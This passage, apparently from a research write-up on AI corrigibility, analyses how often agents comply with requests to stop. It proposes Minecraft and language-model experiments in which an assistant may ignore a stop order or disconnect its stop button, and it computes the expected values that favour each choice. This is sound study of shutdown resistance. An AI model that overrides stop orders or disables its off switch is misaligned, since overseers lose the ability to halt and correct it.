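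The timing of the requests is a little more relevant to the argument. A model probably has more information about what the user wants late in a session than early on, so it might be expected to comply less. On the first set of tasks, non-compliance rose from 0.3 per cent near the start to 1.2 per cent near the end, but on Terminal-Bench it peaked at 4.5 per cent around the middle and fell to 1.9 per cent. Even the rise is hard to interpret, because a model near the end of a session also has less work left, and several wrote that they were nearly finished.

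In all three settings, models were most willing to stop when the request said that the task had been cancelled and nobody would use the result. An agent that was unsure of its objective would respond to this news because it indicates whether the work is still wanted, but so would a model that simply understood the message.

### An experiment that would test the argument

A direct test would vary what an agent knows about the objective, keep everything else the same, and measure whether the agent lets a person stop it. The Minecraft game would be a good first setting because the experimenters can read the assistant's probabilities from its network. They would add a stop order that the assistant can obey or ignore, and vary how much of the plan they show the assistant, from none of it to all of it.

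Suppose the assistant wants to add a wing to the house. The wing gains 10 points if the player wants it and loses 10 if she doesn't, and stopping scores 0. The player gives the wrong order a known percentage of the time, whether or not she wants the wing. An assistant that defers only from uncertainty should then respond to an order to stop as follows:

| How sure it was that she wants the wing | She is wrong 5% of the time | She is wrong 20% of the time |
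|---|---|---|
| 60% | Obeys | Obeys |
| 90% | Obeys | Ignores her |
| 99% | Ignores her | Ignores her |

An assistant that had simply learned to obey would stop in all six cases. Some assistants should also get a convincing but false plan. If they ignored the player as readily as those with the true plan, that would demonstrate the failure Yudkowsky and Carey worry about.

The same test on a language model would need more controls. The experimenters would have to check how sure the model was of what the user wanted, perhaps by having it bet on the answer, and let it verify that the order was genuine. They would also have to compare models with and without training to obey, and count how often a model obeyed separately from how often it asked questions.

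The experimenters could test whether an agent resists before it has learned by letting the assistant disconnect the stop button at the start of the game. Suppose it is 60 per cent sure that the player wants the wing, and she is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If it will never see the plan, keeping the button is worth 5.5 points and disconnecting it is worth 2. If it expects to see the plan before it builds, keeping the button is worth 5.7 and disconnecting it is worth 6. The assistant is equally uncertain in both games when it makes this choice, so if it keeps the button in only one of them, the difference must come from what it expects to learn without her.
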